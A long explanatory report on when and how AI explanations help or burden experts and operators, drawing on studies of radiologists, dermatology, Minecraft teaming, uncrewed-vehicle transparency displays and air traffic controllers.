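Saving time is useful only if people have something else to do with it. An emergency department with a full waiting room resembles the alien task, because every minute spent on one patient delays another. An air traffic controller with only two flights on her screen, however, gains almost nothing by accepting advice 14 seconds sooner.

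Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it as a strategy. The controller makes a mistake by the first standard whenever she accepts wrong advice, but her strategy was reasonable if the system was more likely to be right than she was, given what she could know at the time. The counts of overreliance in these experiments are based on outcomes, so they include some reasonable decisions to accept advice that turned out to be wrong.

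The controller can better judge when to check the system's advice if she learns before she is busy how often it is wrong. Suppose tests on past cases show that the advice is wrong 1% of the time in clear weather and 20% of the time near storms. A 20-second check still reveals half of the errors, and a wrong turn still wastes 600 seconds. When she is busy, her time is worth double, so the check counts as 40 seconds. In clear weather, checking saves her an average of 0.01 × 0.50 × 600 = 3 seconds, so she should accept the advice. Near a storm, it saves her an average of 0.20 × 0.50 × 600 = 60 seconds, so she should check even when she is busy.

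## What experts need from an explanation

An experienced air traffic controller checks the system's advice differently from a trainee. When the system advises turning Flight 12 left, a trainee may have to work out why the plane should turn at all. An experienced controller has probably already noticed the conflict with another aircraft, and mainly wants to know whether the advice accounts for something she has missed.

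### Larger chunks

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good club player about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces stood at random, the master did no better than the others. He did better on real positions because he had learned to see familiar groups of pieces and remembered each group as one chunk, not because his memory was better in general.

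An experienced air traffic controller may see two converging flights and a storm as a single pattern, while a trainee has to remember each altitude and heading separately. An explanation that lists feature weights splits that pattern into separate parts. Memory research therefore predicts that a familiar phrase such as "crossing traffic, weather right" could be a complete explanation for the experienced controller, but the trainee would have to work out the details behind it.

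The random chess positions also show that skill can be narrow. A radiologist who recognises pneumonia at a glance may be a beginner at reading a chart of feature weights.

### How experts recognise what to do

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions they had made at fires. In about 80% of 156 decisions, the commanders had not compared options. They had recognised the kind of fire they were facing and known what to do. Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes the process in four steps:

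1. The expert recognises the situation as a familiar kind. This tells her which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what action usually works.
2. If the situation is unfamiliar, or something happens that she didn't expect, she looks for more information until she can explain it.
3. She imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular case.
4. If she foresees no problem, she acts. If she does, she adjusts the action or moves on to the next most typical one, and takes the first that seems good enough.

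Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire. The water had no effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards.

The model suggests that an expert needs little explanation when the advice matches what she already planned to do. When it doesn't match, the explanation should address the difference. If she was about to turn Flight 12 right, she needs to know that the airspace there has just closed. A table that scores five possible turns would help her compare options, which she wasn't doing. An explanation can also make a prediction that she can check against what happens, such as "Flight 40 will stay level for the next six minutes".

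Klein's evidence comes mostly from people's memories of their own decisions, and they may remember those decisions as more orderly than they were. Recognition can also mislead. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of intuition, agreed that expert intuition can be trusted only when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had the chance to learn them. A controller sees within minutes whether a turn has worked, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Even a skilled controller would have no reliable intuition about an AI system that her employer installed last week.

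### When help becomes a burden

Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller found in the late 1990s that guidance can stop helping as people learn. They taught trainee electricians to read wiring diagrams. Beginners learned more from diagrams with written explanations built in. As the trainees gained experience, this advantage disappeared, and eventually they did better with the diagram alone. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. They usually explain it this way: skilled readers already know the information in the text but find it hard to ignore, so they use up working memory reading it and comparing it with what they know.

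These experiments measured learning rather than decisions. If the effect carries over to AI advice, even a clear and faithful explanation would have a drawback for experts. Suppose a controller receives 100 pieces of advice, and each explanation takes 4 seconds to read. Without explanations, she spends 15 seconds working out the reason for each piece of advice that puzzles her. A trainee finds 50 pieces puzzling, and an expert finds 10.

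| | Seconds spent reading | Seconds saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee, every explanation shown | 400 | 750 | 350 saved |
| Expert, every explanation shown | 400 | 150 | 250 lost |
| Expert, explanations opened only when puzzled | 40 | 150 | 110 saved |

Showing explanations on request seems better for experts, but they may ask only about advice that surprises them. If the system makes a mistake that matches an air traffic controller's own habits, such as always turning flights left in a particular sector, she may not open the explanation that might have revealed it.

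### Building a house with a robot

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations during a live task in the video game Minecraft. A player and a software robot worked together to complete a four-level house of 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The robot could gather materials and make some of the parts, but only the player could build.

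Players could always see the game from the robot's viewpoint. In one condition they had no other help. In another they also saw a short status explanation, such as "Chop Birch Wood". In the third they saw the decision tree that the robot used to choose its next job, with the current path highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game without playing and answered questions every two minutes about the three parts of situation awareness. Explanations made no reliable difference to whether people knew what was happening. Both kinds helped people understand how the robot made decisions, and the tree helped more than the status phrase. Compared with no explanation, only the tree reliably improved people's predictions of the robot's behaviour.

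The second experiment had 30 players, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Each player first built the house alone. Their times fell into two clusters, which the researchers labelled experts (17 players) and novices (13). Each player then built it three more times with the robot, once in each condition.

Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. The tree did not help them, although people had learned the most from it in the first experiment. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. The slowdown was 2.09 times its standard error, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Experts also took longer when the display showed the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as the robot's own plans. Yet players overall rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than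 the robot with no explanation.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate a robot designed to cooperate, so the display mostly distracted them. This fits the expertise reversal effect, but the groups were small, and the researchers divided the players only after seeing their building times. The experts were fast players aged 18 to 23, not professionals with years of training.

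In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) later compared written and spoken explanations in a cooking game. Their AI partner had learned to play, whereas Paleja and colleagues had written their robot's decision trees by hand. Players in a pilot test found constant explanations overwhelming, so the researchers limited explanations to moments that mattered for teamwork, such as when the player blocked the AI's path, and left at least six seconds between explanations.

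| | Players | Average improvement per session |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14 | 5.4 points |
| Text | 14 | 8.0 points |
| Speech | 10 | 11.2 points |

Players who saw explanations averaged 114 points, compared with 125 for players who didn't. Neither this difference nor the differences in improvement were statistically significant. The experiment was too small to detect moderate effects, and nearly all the players were experienced gamers, so it couldn't show whether novices benefit. In practice, several players didn't notice the text until later sessions. The AI also sometimes changed its plan after announcing it, so an explanation that was faithful when it appeared could be wrong two seconds later.

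### Doctors reading scans

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors correct advice about chest X-rays, sometimes with marks on the image showing where the problem was. The marks improved the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.66%, which brought them level with radiologists. Radiologists' accuracy improved by 3.41%, but this gain could be due to chance.

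The two gains are close, so this is weak evidence that explanations help radiologists less. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help radiologists substantially too. A radiologist usually knows where to look, so she learns something new from a mark only when the problem is hard to see. Because the advice was always correct, the experiment couldn't show whether marks also make doctors accept wrong advice.

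The form of the explanation matters as well. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, cite a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues that compared local explanations, which concern the case at hand, with global ones, which concern how the system works in general. The local explanation was a box around the suspicious part of the X-ray. The global one was a typical image of the disease, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, made these shares of correct diagnoses:

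| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local explanation (box) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global explanation (typical image) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

When the AI was right, doctors made better diagnoses with boxes than with typical images. Radiologists had this benefit only when the AI reported low confidence, and other doctors only when it reported high confidence. Boxes also led doctors to spend less time on the advice and to accept it more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, about three-quarters of diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Every doctor saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how either kind compares with none.

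Longer explanations can help radiologists too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 cases to 101 radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists who saw the steps were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Specialists working on cases in their own field also did better with the steps than without AI.

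Part of this benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to explain its steps and in 75% when asked only for a diagnosis. The steps had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, although few of these cases left much room for improvement. Another analysis, which adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy across all the cases, still favoured the steps.

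Radiologists were no better at rejecting errors with the steps than with a plain diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the steps, 30.6% with a plain diagnosis and 80.0% with the list, counting its first suggestion. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options can look like a complete set, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

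### Lay people and doctors judging skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI's diagnosis came with its confidence alone, similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or a plain-language explanation from a language model.

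The plain-language explanations had the largest effects on lay people, as Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports. Their accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If these figures are percentage points, and a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, lay people gain overall only if

13 × a > 21 × (1 − a)

This requires the AI's accuracy, a, to be above 21/34, or about 62%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, they would gain an average of 0.80 × 13 − 0.20 × 21 = 6.2 points. With one that is right half the time, they would lose an average of 4 points.

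Wrong advice did not reduce the physicians' accuracy. Medical students accepted it more readily than physicians did, so practice seems to protect people in a way that study alone does not. But physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when the answer came with a plain-language explanation.

The meaning of "expert" varies across these experiments. Xu and colleagues' physicians were experts compared with the public, but they were not skin specialists. Gaube and colleagues counted doctors with similar general training as non-experts because they were not radiologists. General doctors may therefore know enough to resist a bad explanation but still have something to learn from a good one.

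*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study with dermatology clinicians. The AI first checked an image for features that dermatologists have names for, such as "plaque" or "scale", then used these to judge whether the condition was malignant. The clinicians could correct the AI about a feature and see whether its verdict changed.

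The 12 clinicians were right about 78.3% of the images, while the AI alone was right about 70%. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped. The clinicians' corrections are more informative, since only 14 of their 93 changes to the features changed the AI's verdict. The changes often made the list of features more accurate but not the verdict, which suggests that the AI weighted the features differently than a clinician would. Explanations in an expert's own vocabulary can mislead her in this way, because she will assume that the AI uses a feature such as "scale" as she does.

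In the same paper, 104 lay people played the card game Blackjack with advice from an AI. The explanations listed simple facts, such as the total value of the player's cards. With an accurate AI, players chose the right move 91.0% of the time when they saw these facts and 84.6% when they didn't. With a less accurate AI, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Each group had only 13 people, and the improvement was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the groups.

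### Checking a night's sleep

Kraft and colleagues' own study shows what experts can gain when they have time. Eight professionals each marked brief awakenings in about 12 hours of patients' sleep recordings. They worked without AI, with the AI's marks alone, or with a transparent version that also showed the AI's confidence and which signals had influenced it. They got the AI's help either from the start or as a check after they had finished.

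When the professionals used the AI as a check, their median performance at identifying individual awakenings was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the marks alone. It also took them longer. Most preferred help from the start, which was faster. Seven of the eight were willing to use the system with few or no changes.

The researchers measured performance against the clinical scoring standard they had used to train the AI. The professionals may therefore have improved partly by moving closer to one clinic's conventions, which matters because sleep experts often disagree about what counts as an awakening. The transparent version also combined several kinds of information, so the result doesn't show whether the reasons or the confidence scores helped more.

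### AI experts

An AI expert, unlike a doctor or controller, is usually looking for faults in the system itself, often before anyone uses it. She therefore has time to study an explanation, and needs one that is faithful and fairly complete.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted people's incomes, using popular tools that show how much each input affects the output. The researchers had planted faults in the data, for example by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38. Some participants noticed odd patterns in the charts but made up reasons for them, and others accepted the charts without question. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed, but many had accepted the model after a superficial reading.

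These people understood machine learning, so a lack of technical training does not fully explain what happened. Another explanation, based on Klein's model, is that a chart in a familiar format may look normal to a data scientist, who then has no reason to investigate. Before opening the chart, she could write down what she expects, such as a smooth rise in income with age. A sudden jump at 38 would then contradict her prediction. Kaur and colleagues did not test this remedy.

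### Why the results differ

One reason these studies disagree is that some tasks continue while people read. Minecraft players lost building time while they read the decision tree. The sleep professionals also took longer with the transparent AI, but their recordings didn't change in the meantime. Time pressure doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since novices in the same game benefited from a short phrase. Deadlines also affect experts, since the pathologists relied more on AI during a countdown.

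The explanation must also contain something the expert doesn't already know. Marks on an X-ray seemed to help radiologists most in the hardest case, while the Minecraft experts apparently learned little they could use. Designers could test this by asking experts to predict the advice and the reason for it before they see either. If experienced controllers nearly always know that a turn is due to crossing traffic, the display can leave that out and show the closed airspace they didn't know about instead.

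Results also depend on whether the AI's advice is correct. The doctors in Gaube and colleagues' study saw only correct advice, so any explanation that encouraged them to accept it would have improved their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists were more confident and trusted the AI more when it gave explanations, which helps only when the advice is correct.

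*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of written and visual explanations of medical images, found that explanations help when the explanation and the AI's diagnosis are both correct or both wrong, and do harm when only one of them is correct. Suppose the system tells the controller to turn Flight 12 left because Flight 40 is at the same altitude and there is a storm to the right. Both facts are true, but a third flight is approaching from the left. A trainee who checks each statement will find nothing wrong, but an experienced controller is more likely to catch the mistake because she knows what else the explanation should have included.

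## What operators need while a task is running

An explanation that appears during a task has to help the operator follow the situation as well as judge the advice. While an air traffic controller reads about Flight 12, every other aircraft on her screen keeps moving. She can notice another flight approaching from the left only if she has kept track of traffic that the explanation doesn't mention.

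### Three levels of awareness and of transparency

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. The first is perceiving what is there, as when the controller notices that Flights 12 and 40 are at the same altitude. The second is understanding what it means, as when the controller recognizes that their paths conflict. The third is projecting what will happen next, as when the controller works out that they will pass 3 miles apart in six minutes. A mistake at one level carries over to the next, so a controller who misreads an altitude will also misjudge the conflict.

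Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted these levels to the design of automated systems in 2014. Their model sorts the information on a display into what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. In operator research, a display's transparency is how much of this it shows. The advice to the controller might look like this:

| Level | What the display adds | Example |
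|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's aim and proposed action | Turn Flight 12 left 20 degrees to keep it 5 miles from Flight 40. |
| 2 | Its reasons | Storm to the right. Another flight directly above. |
| 3 | The results it expects, and how sure it is | The flights will pass 7 miles apart. The storm may drift left after ten minutes. |

A display can be faithful at the third level only if the system makes predictions. A system that learned from old records to turn flights left might never calculate the 7 miles. Engineers could add a separate program to calculate the distance, and the controller would find it useful, but the distance would not be part of the system's reason for choosing the turn.

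### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

Many experiments on transparency use a military task in which people decide which uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues gave participants eight missions at each of the three levels of transparency. An AI recommended a first- and second-choice plan, but its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because the AI lacked outside information, such as what the commander intended. As transparency increased, people made better choices and trusted the AI more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

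In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested 193 people, mostly students, on a similar task. In each of 120 missions, participants had 60 seconds to compare two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Hazards such as thunderstorms changed these figures. An AI recommended one vehicle, and participants decided whether to accept the recommendation and whether the AI's information was accurate.

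Everyone saw bar charts of the AI's final figures. For the high-transparency group, the charts also had a symbol for each hazard the AI had considered and the number it had added or subtracted. Suppose a vehicle normally takes 30 minutes and a storm adds 14, but the AI adds only 10. The simpler chart shows only the total of 40, so the operator has to add 30 and 14 herself to find the mistake. The fuller chart also shows "+10" beside a storm symbol, so she only has to compare it with the "+14" on her map.

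| | Simpler chart | Fuller chart |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice and judged the information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

Saving 4.5 seconds on each of 120 missions would free 9 minutes. But the fuller chart did not help people reject wrong advice. When the AI was 90% reliable, they rejected about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations with either chart. When it was only 65% reliable, people with the fuller chart rejected more, at 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people look less closely at the information when a system has a good record, which fits the cost-benefit account of checking.

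### Why confidence ratings did not help

A display can also show how sure the system is. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions of the same kind, with up to 25 seconds for each. The AI was right 75% of the time. Each student did half the missions with a basic display and half with a fuller one. About half the students also saw whether the AI was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90% and 60%.

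With the fuller display, people accepted 91% of the right recommendations, compared with 86% with the basic one. They rejected 73% and 72% of the wrong ones. For every 100 missions, the number of correct choices was therefore

Fuller display: 75 × 0.91 + 25 × 0.73 = 86.5

Basic display: 75 × 0.86 + 25 × 0.72 = 82.5

During practice, the same students had chosen correctly about 83% of the time without any AI. So advice with few reasons saved them a couple of seconds per mission but did not make them more accurate, even though they had more experience by then.

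The confidence ratings had no overall effect on accuracy, speed or workload, although people did pay attention to them. When the AI was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its wrong advice (74%, compared with 64% when it was highly confident). But they also accepted less of its right advice (87%, compared with 91%) and took longer.

A low rating gave people reason to be suspicious but didn't show them what was wrong. Low-rated advice was still more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation would have been right only 40% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on pilots dealing with ice, in which confidence information did help. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was a good rule. They also suggest that ratings might be more useful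 to people who have other tasks at the same time, because they could use the ratings to decide where to focus. Controllers have other tasks to manage, but the students in this experiment did not.

### When extra information costs time

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) report in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* that a meta-analysis and reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues and by van de Merwe and colleagues found that people usually perform better when a system is transparent about its reasons, especially when they are responding to a recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues add that this improvement can come without extra decision time or workload. However, they cite a 2021 experiment with uncrewed vehicles in which greater transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

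Some of the disagreement about time depends on what researchers compare a transparent display with. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose vehicles while seeing no added information, the simpler bar charts or the fuller ones. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without.

| Added information | Average time for a correct decision | Workload, out of 100 |
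|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Simpler charts | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| Fuller charts | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

People were again faster with the fuller charts than with the simpler ones, but they were fastest with no charts. The time saved in 2023 was therefore relative to a display that showed the AI's totals without its working. Such a display may be especially slow to use because it gives the operator something to check but leaves her to do the arithmetic. The comparison with no charts is not quite even, though, because only the students who saw charts had to say after each mission whether the information was accurate, which gave them a reason to study it.

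The same experiment tested whether people would use the information better if they weren't given a recommendation. Without recommendations, they were slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate (94% compared with 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% compared with 89%) and took about a second longer. Added information improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation. This result is tentative because a direct test found no reliable difference in how much the information helped with and without recommendations.

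Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their fuller charts were quick to use because they relied on symbols and bars, whereas many earlier displays used text. Patton and colleagues tested a written explanation in an experiment where 126 people had to work out which of six moving ships on a screen was hunting or shadowing their own. In earlier studies, people without help had managed this only about half the time. An AI highlighted the likeliest ship, and half of the participants also got a statement of why it had chosen that one. People usually followed the highlight, which made them faster and more accurate, but the statement had little effect. Patton and colleagues point out that reading can compete with the task for attention, and that people may not look at an explanation.

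None of these experiments gave people the same reasons in symbols and in text, so the case for symbols rests on comparing different tasks. A storm symbol is quick to read because everyone knows what it means, but a reason like "the right turn is available only until the airspace closes at 14:30" would be hard to draw.

The difficulty of the situation matters too. In 2024 Koen van de Merwe and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators, varying the system's transparency and the complexity of the situation. Tatasciore and colleagues list this among the studies of experts that generally support transparency, but they also cite it when they advise care in using transparency when decisions are urgent. Urgency matters because a navigator has to understand the system's plan before she can decide whether to step in, and a fuller display gives her more to understand in the time she has.

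These results are consistent with each other if extra information saves time when it replaces work and slows people down when it adds work. People choosing vehicles had to do sums, and the fuller charts did part of each sum for them. People watching for a hostile ship had to follow the movements anyway, and the statement gave them something else to read. In a difficult situation, a display can save more work, but people have less attention left for it. Designers therefore can't assume that a display that saves time on a quiet shift will also save time on a busy one.

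### Letting operators choose how much to see

One way to avoid burdening a busy operator is to let her ask for more information when she wants it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which students could choose between the basic and the fuller display on each mission.

The 73 students in the first experiment chose the fuller display on 39% of missions, and the 88 in the second chose it on 43%. Of those 88, 21 never chose it and 12 always did. In the first experiment, students chose it more often for missions they had rated as harder, but not reliably more often when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus. Having the choice made students no more accurate than having either display all the time.

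The fuller display did not reliably improve overall accuracy in these two experiments, so students had little to gain by choosing it. To see whether this was unusual, the researchers pooled six of their group's experiments. Across all six, people with fuller displays accepted more correct advice, made correct decisions faster, reported lower workload and trusted the AI more. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the AI in general.

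Practice may also matter. In the second experiment, students who used the fuller display in their first set of missions did no better than those who started with the basic one. In the last set, students with the fuller display were faster and better at telling right advice from wrong than those with the basic one. Operators may therefore need training on a new display before it saves them time, and a short trial could make a good design look ineffective.

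Letting operators choose what information to see could still save time when the alternative is a long explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment in which people either requested information as they needed it or stepped through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could request it decided faster and were about as accurate as the others.

### What air traffic controllers ask for

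Students in these experiments dealt with one mission at a time. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries. The controllers imagined that they were managing a busy sector and that an AI had found a conflict and proposed a solution. They then said whether they would want an explanation for each of 11 purposes, including these:

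| Purpose or situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Explaining a decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the AI | 4 of 8 |
| The advice matches the controller's own plan | 1 of 8, on request |

Klein's model of expert decisions would predict the last row. The first two rows are more surprising, because the controllers ranked reports and talking to supervisors as the least important of the 11 purposes. They ranked safety first, although with only eight people these differences could be due to chance. The controllers most wanted explanations they could use once the traffic was under control. Even among those who wanted to learn from the AI or compare similar cases, two said explanations mattered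 more afterwards.

Explanations also seemed a poor way to reduce distrust. Five of the eight did not want one when they doubted a new system, and one said that people who distrust an AI will be sceptical of its explanations too. But another said an explanation could completely change a decision by pointing out something the controller had missed.

For live traffic, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar. They wanted to be able to turn explanations off, and one said keywords would be enough. Another preferred to see explanations rather than hear them, because speech can be misheard. One wanted any explanation to arrive at least two or three minutes before a conflict alert.

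These were opinions about an imaginary system, but trials with prototypes also give reason for caution. Fennedy and colleagues describe two in which controllers preferred a display with no explanation. In the European project MAHALO, adding a diagram or a table of reasons had no clear effect on how controllers responded to advice. Their responses did depend on conformance, or how closely the advice matched how they would have solved the problem. In another project, controllers complained that explanations of take-off delays did not show why the listed factors mattered to their work.

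In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) consulted controllers before choosing what to display. The study is ongoing and has reported only preliminary findings. Controllers watched two AI systems manage simulated traffic on a display that circled the "relevant aircraft", those that limit what a given flight can safely do. One system, Hawk, follows rules and decides only its next instruction. The other, Falcon, plans for many aircraft together, and the display drew its planned paths as lines.

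The circles helped controllers find specific faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by 1 nautical mile every five minutes. A controller who saw only Hawk's instruction might have thought it overcautious without knowing why.

Controllers generally found Hawk easier to follow. They valued Falcon's complete plans but said there was "a lot to interpret". Hawk planned only its next instruction, so the controllers had to judge from its past instructions whether it behaved as if it had a longer plan. They lost trust in a system when they saw it repeat a mistake, and a good explanation should let people do that. However, the controllers were watching and thinking aloud, and Falcon's lines might be harder to use for someone who was also managing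 traffic.

### Explanations during the task and afterwards

Aviation regulators already treat timing as part of a good explanation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing" (quoted by Fennedy and colleagues). The definition doesn't specify how many words or seconds are appropriate, which would differ between a controller's screen and an accident investigation.

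Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, separates explanations used during operations from those for developers and for analysis afterwards. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to systems that may work without a person present, and invited comments until 12 August. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It also suggested that regulators ask whether the role a system gives people is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

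Endsley made a similar distinction between transparency and explanations in 2023. In her account, transparency supports people's awareness of what a system is doing now and will do next, while explanations mainly build the mental model people use to interpret the system. Much of that model can therefore be built in training or in a debriefing, when people have time to think.

Controllers already learn from one another in this way. Fennedy and colleagues' participants described instructors who pause a simulator to explain a complicated situation. With live traffic, instructors talk and point at the radar, because written instructions would take too long. They leave longer discussions until after the session.

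The separation can't be complete. If the system advises a left turn when the controller was about to turn Flight 12 right, she needs a reason immediately, not at a debriefing the next morning. Designers can divide an explanation into layers, with the shortest always visible and the others available when she has time. The table below illustrates this with a design that has not been tested.

| Time available | What the controller could see | What she could do with it |
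|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The new path drawn on the radar, Flight 40 circled, the storm outlined, and the words "Left 20. Passes 7 miles behind Flight 40." | Compare the turn with her own plan and look for traffic in the way |
| 60 seconds | Buttons for "Why not right?" and "Why not climb?", the expected positions of all nearby flights in six minutes, and the age of the weather data | Test the alternative she had in mind and check the forecast |
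| Debriefing | A replay of the traffic, the advice the system gives when engineers remove the storm or move it to the left, and its error rate near past storms | Correct her mental model and decide when to check in future |

People read roughly four words a second, so the eight words in the first layer would take about 2 seconds and leave the controller 3 seconds to look at the radar. The reasoning text at the start of this report has 48 words and would take about 12 seconds. The second layer easily allows enough time for that, but the two flights get closer while she reads, and a later turn usually has to be sharper to leave the same distance between them.

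The first layer also needs to show anything that would make the rest of the display misleading. Suppose the weather feed stopped 20 minutes ago. A controller who sees a storm outlined on the right has no particular reason to check the data's age in the second layer, especially if she was already planning to turn left. The outline itself should change, for example to a dashed line marked "20 min old".
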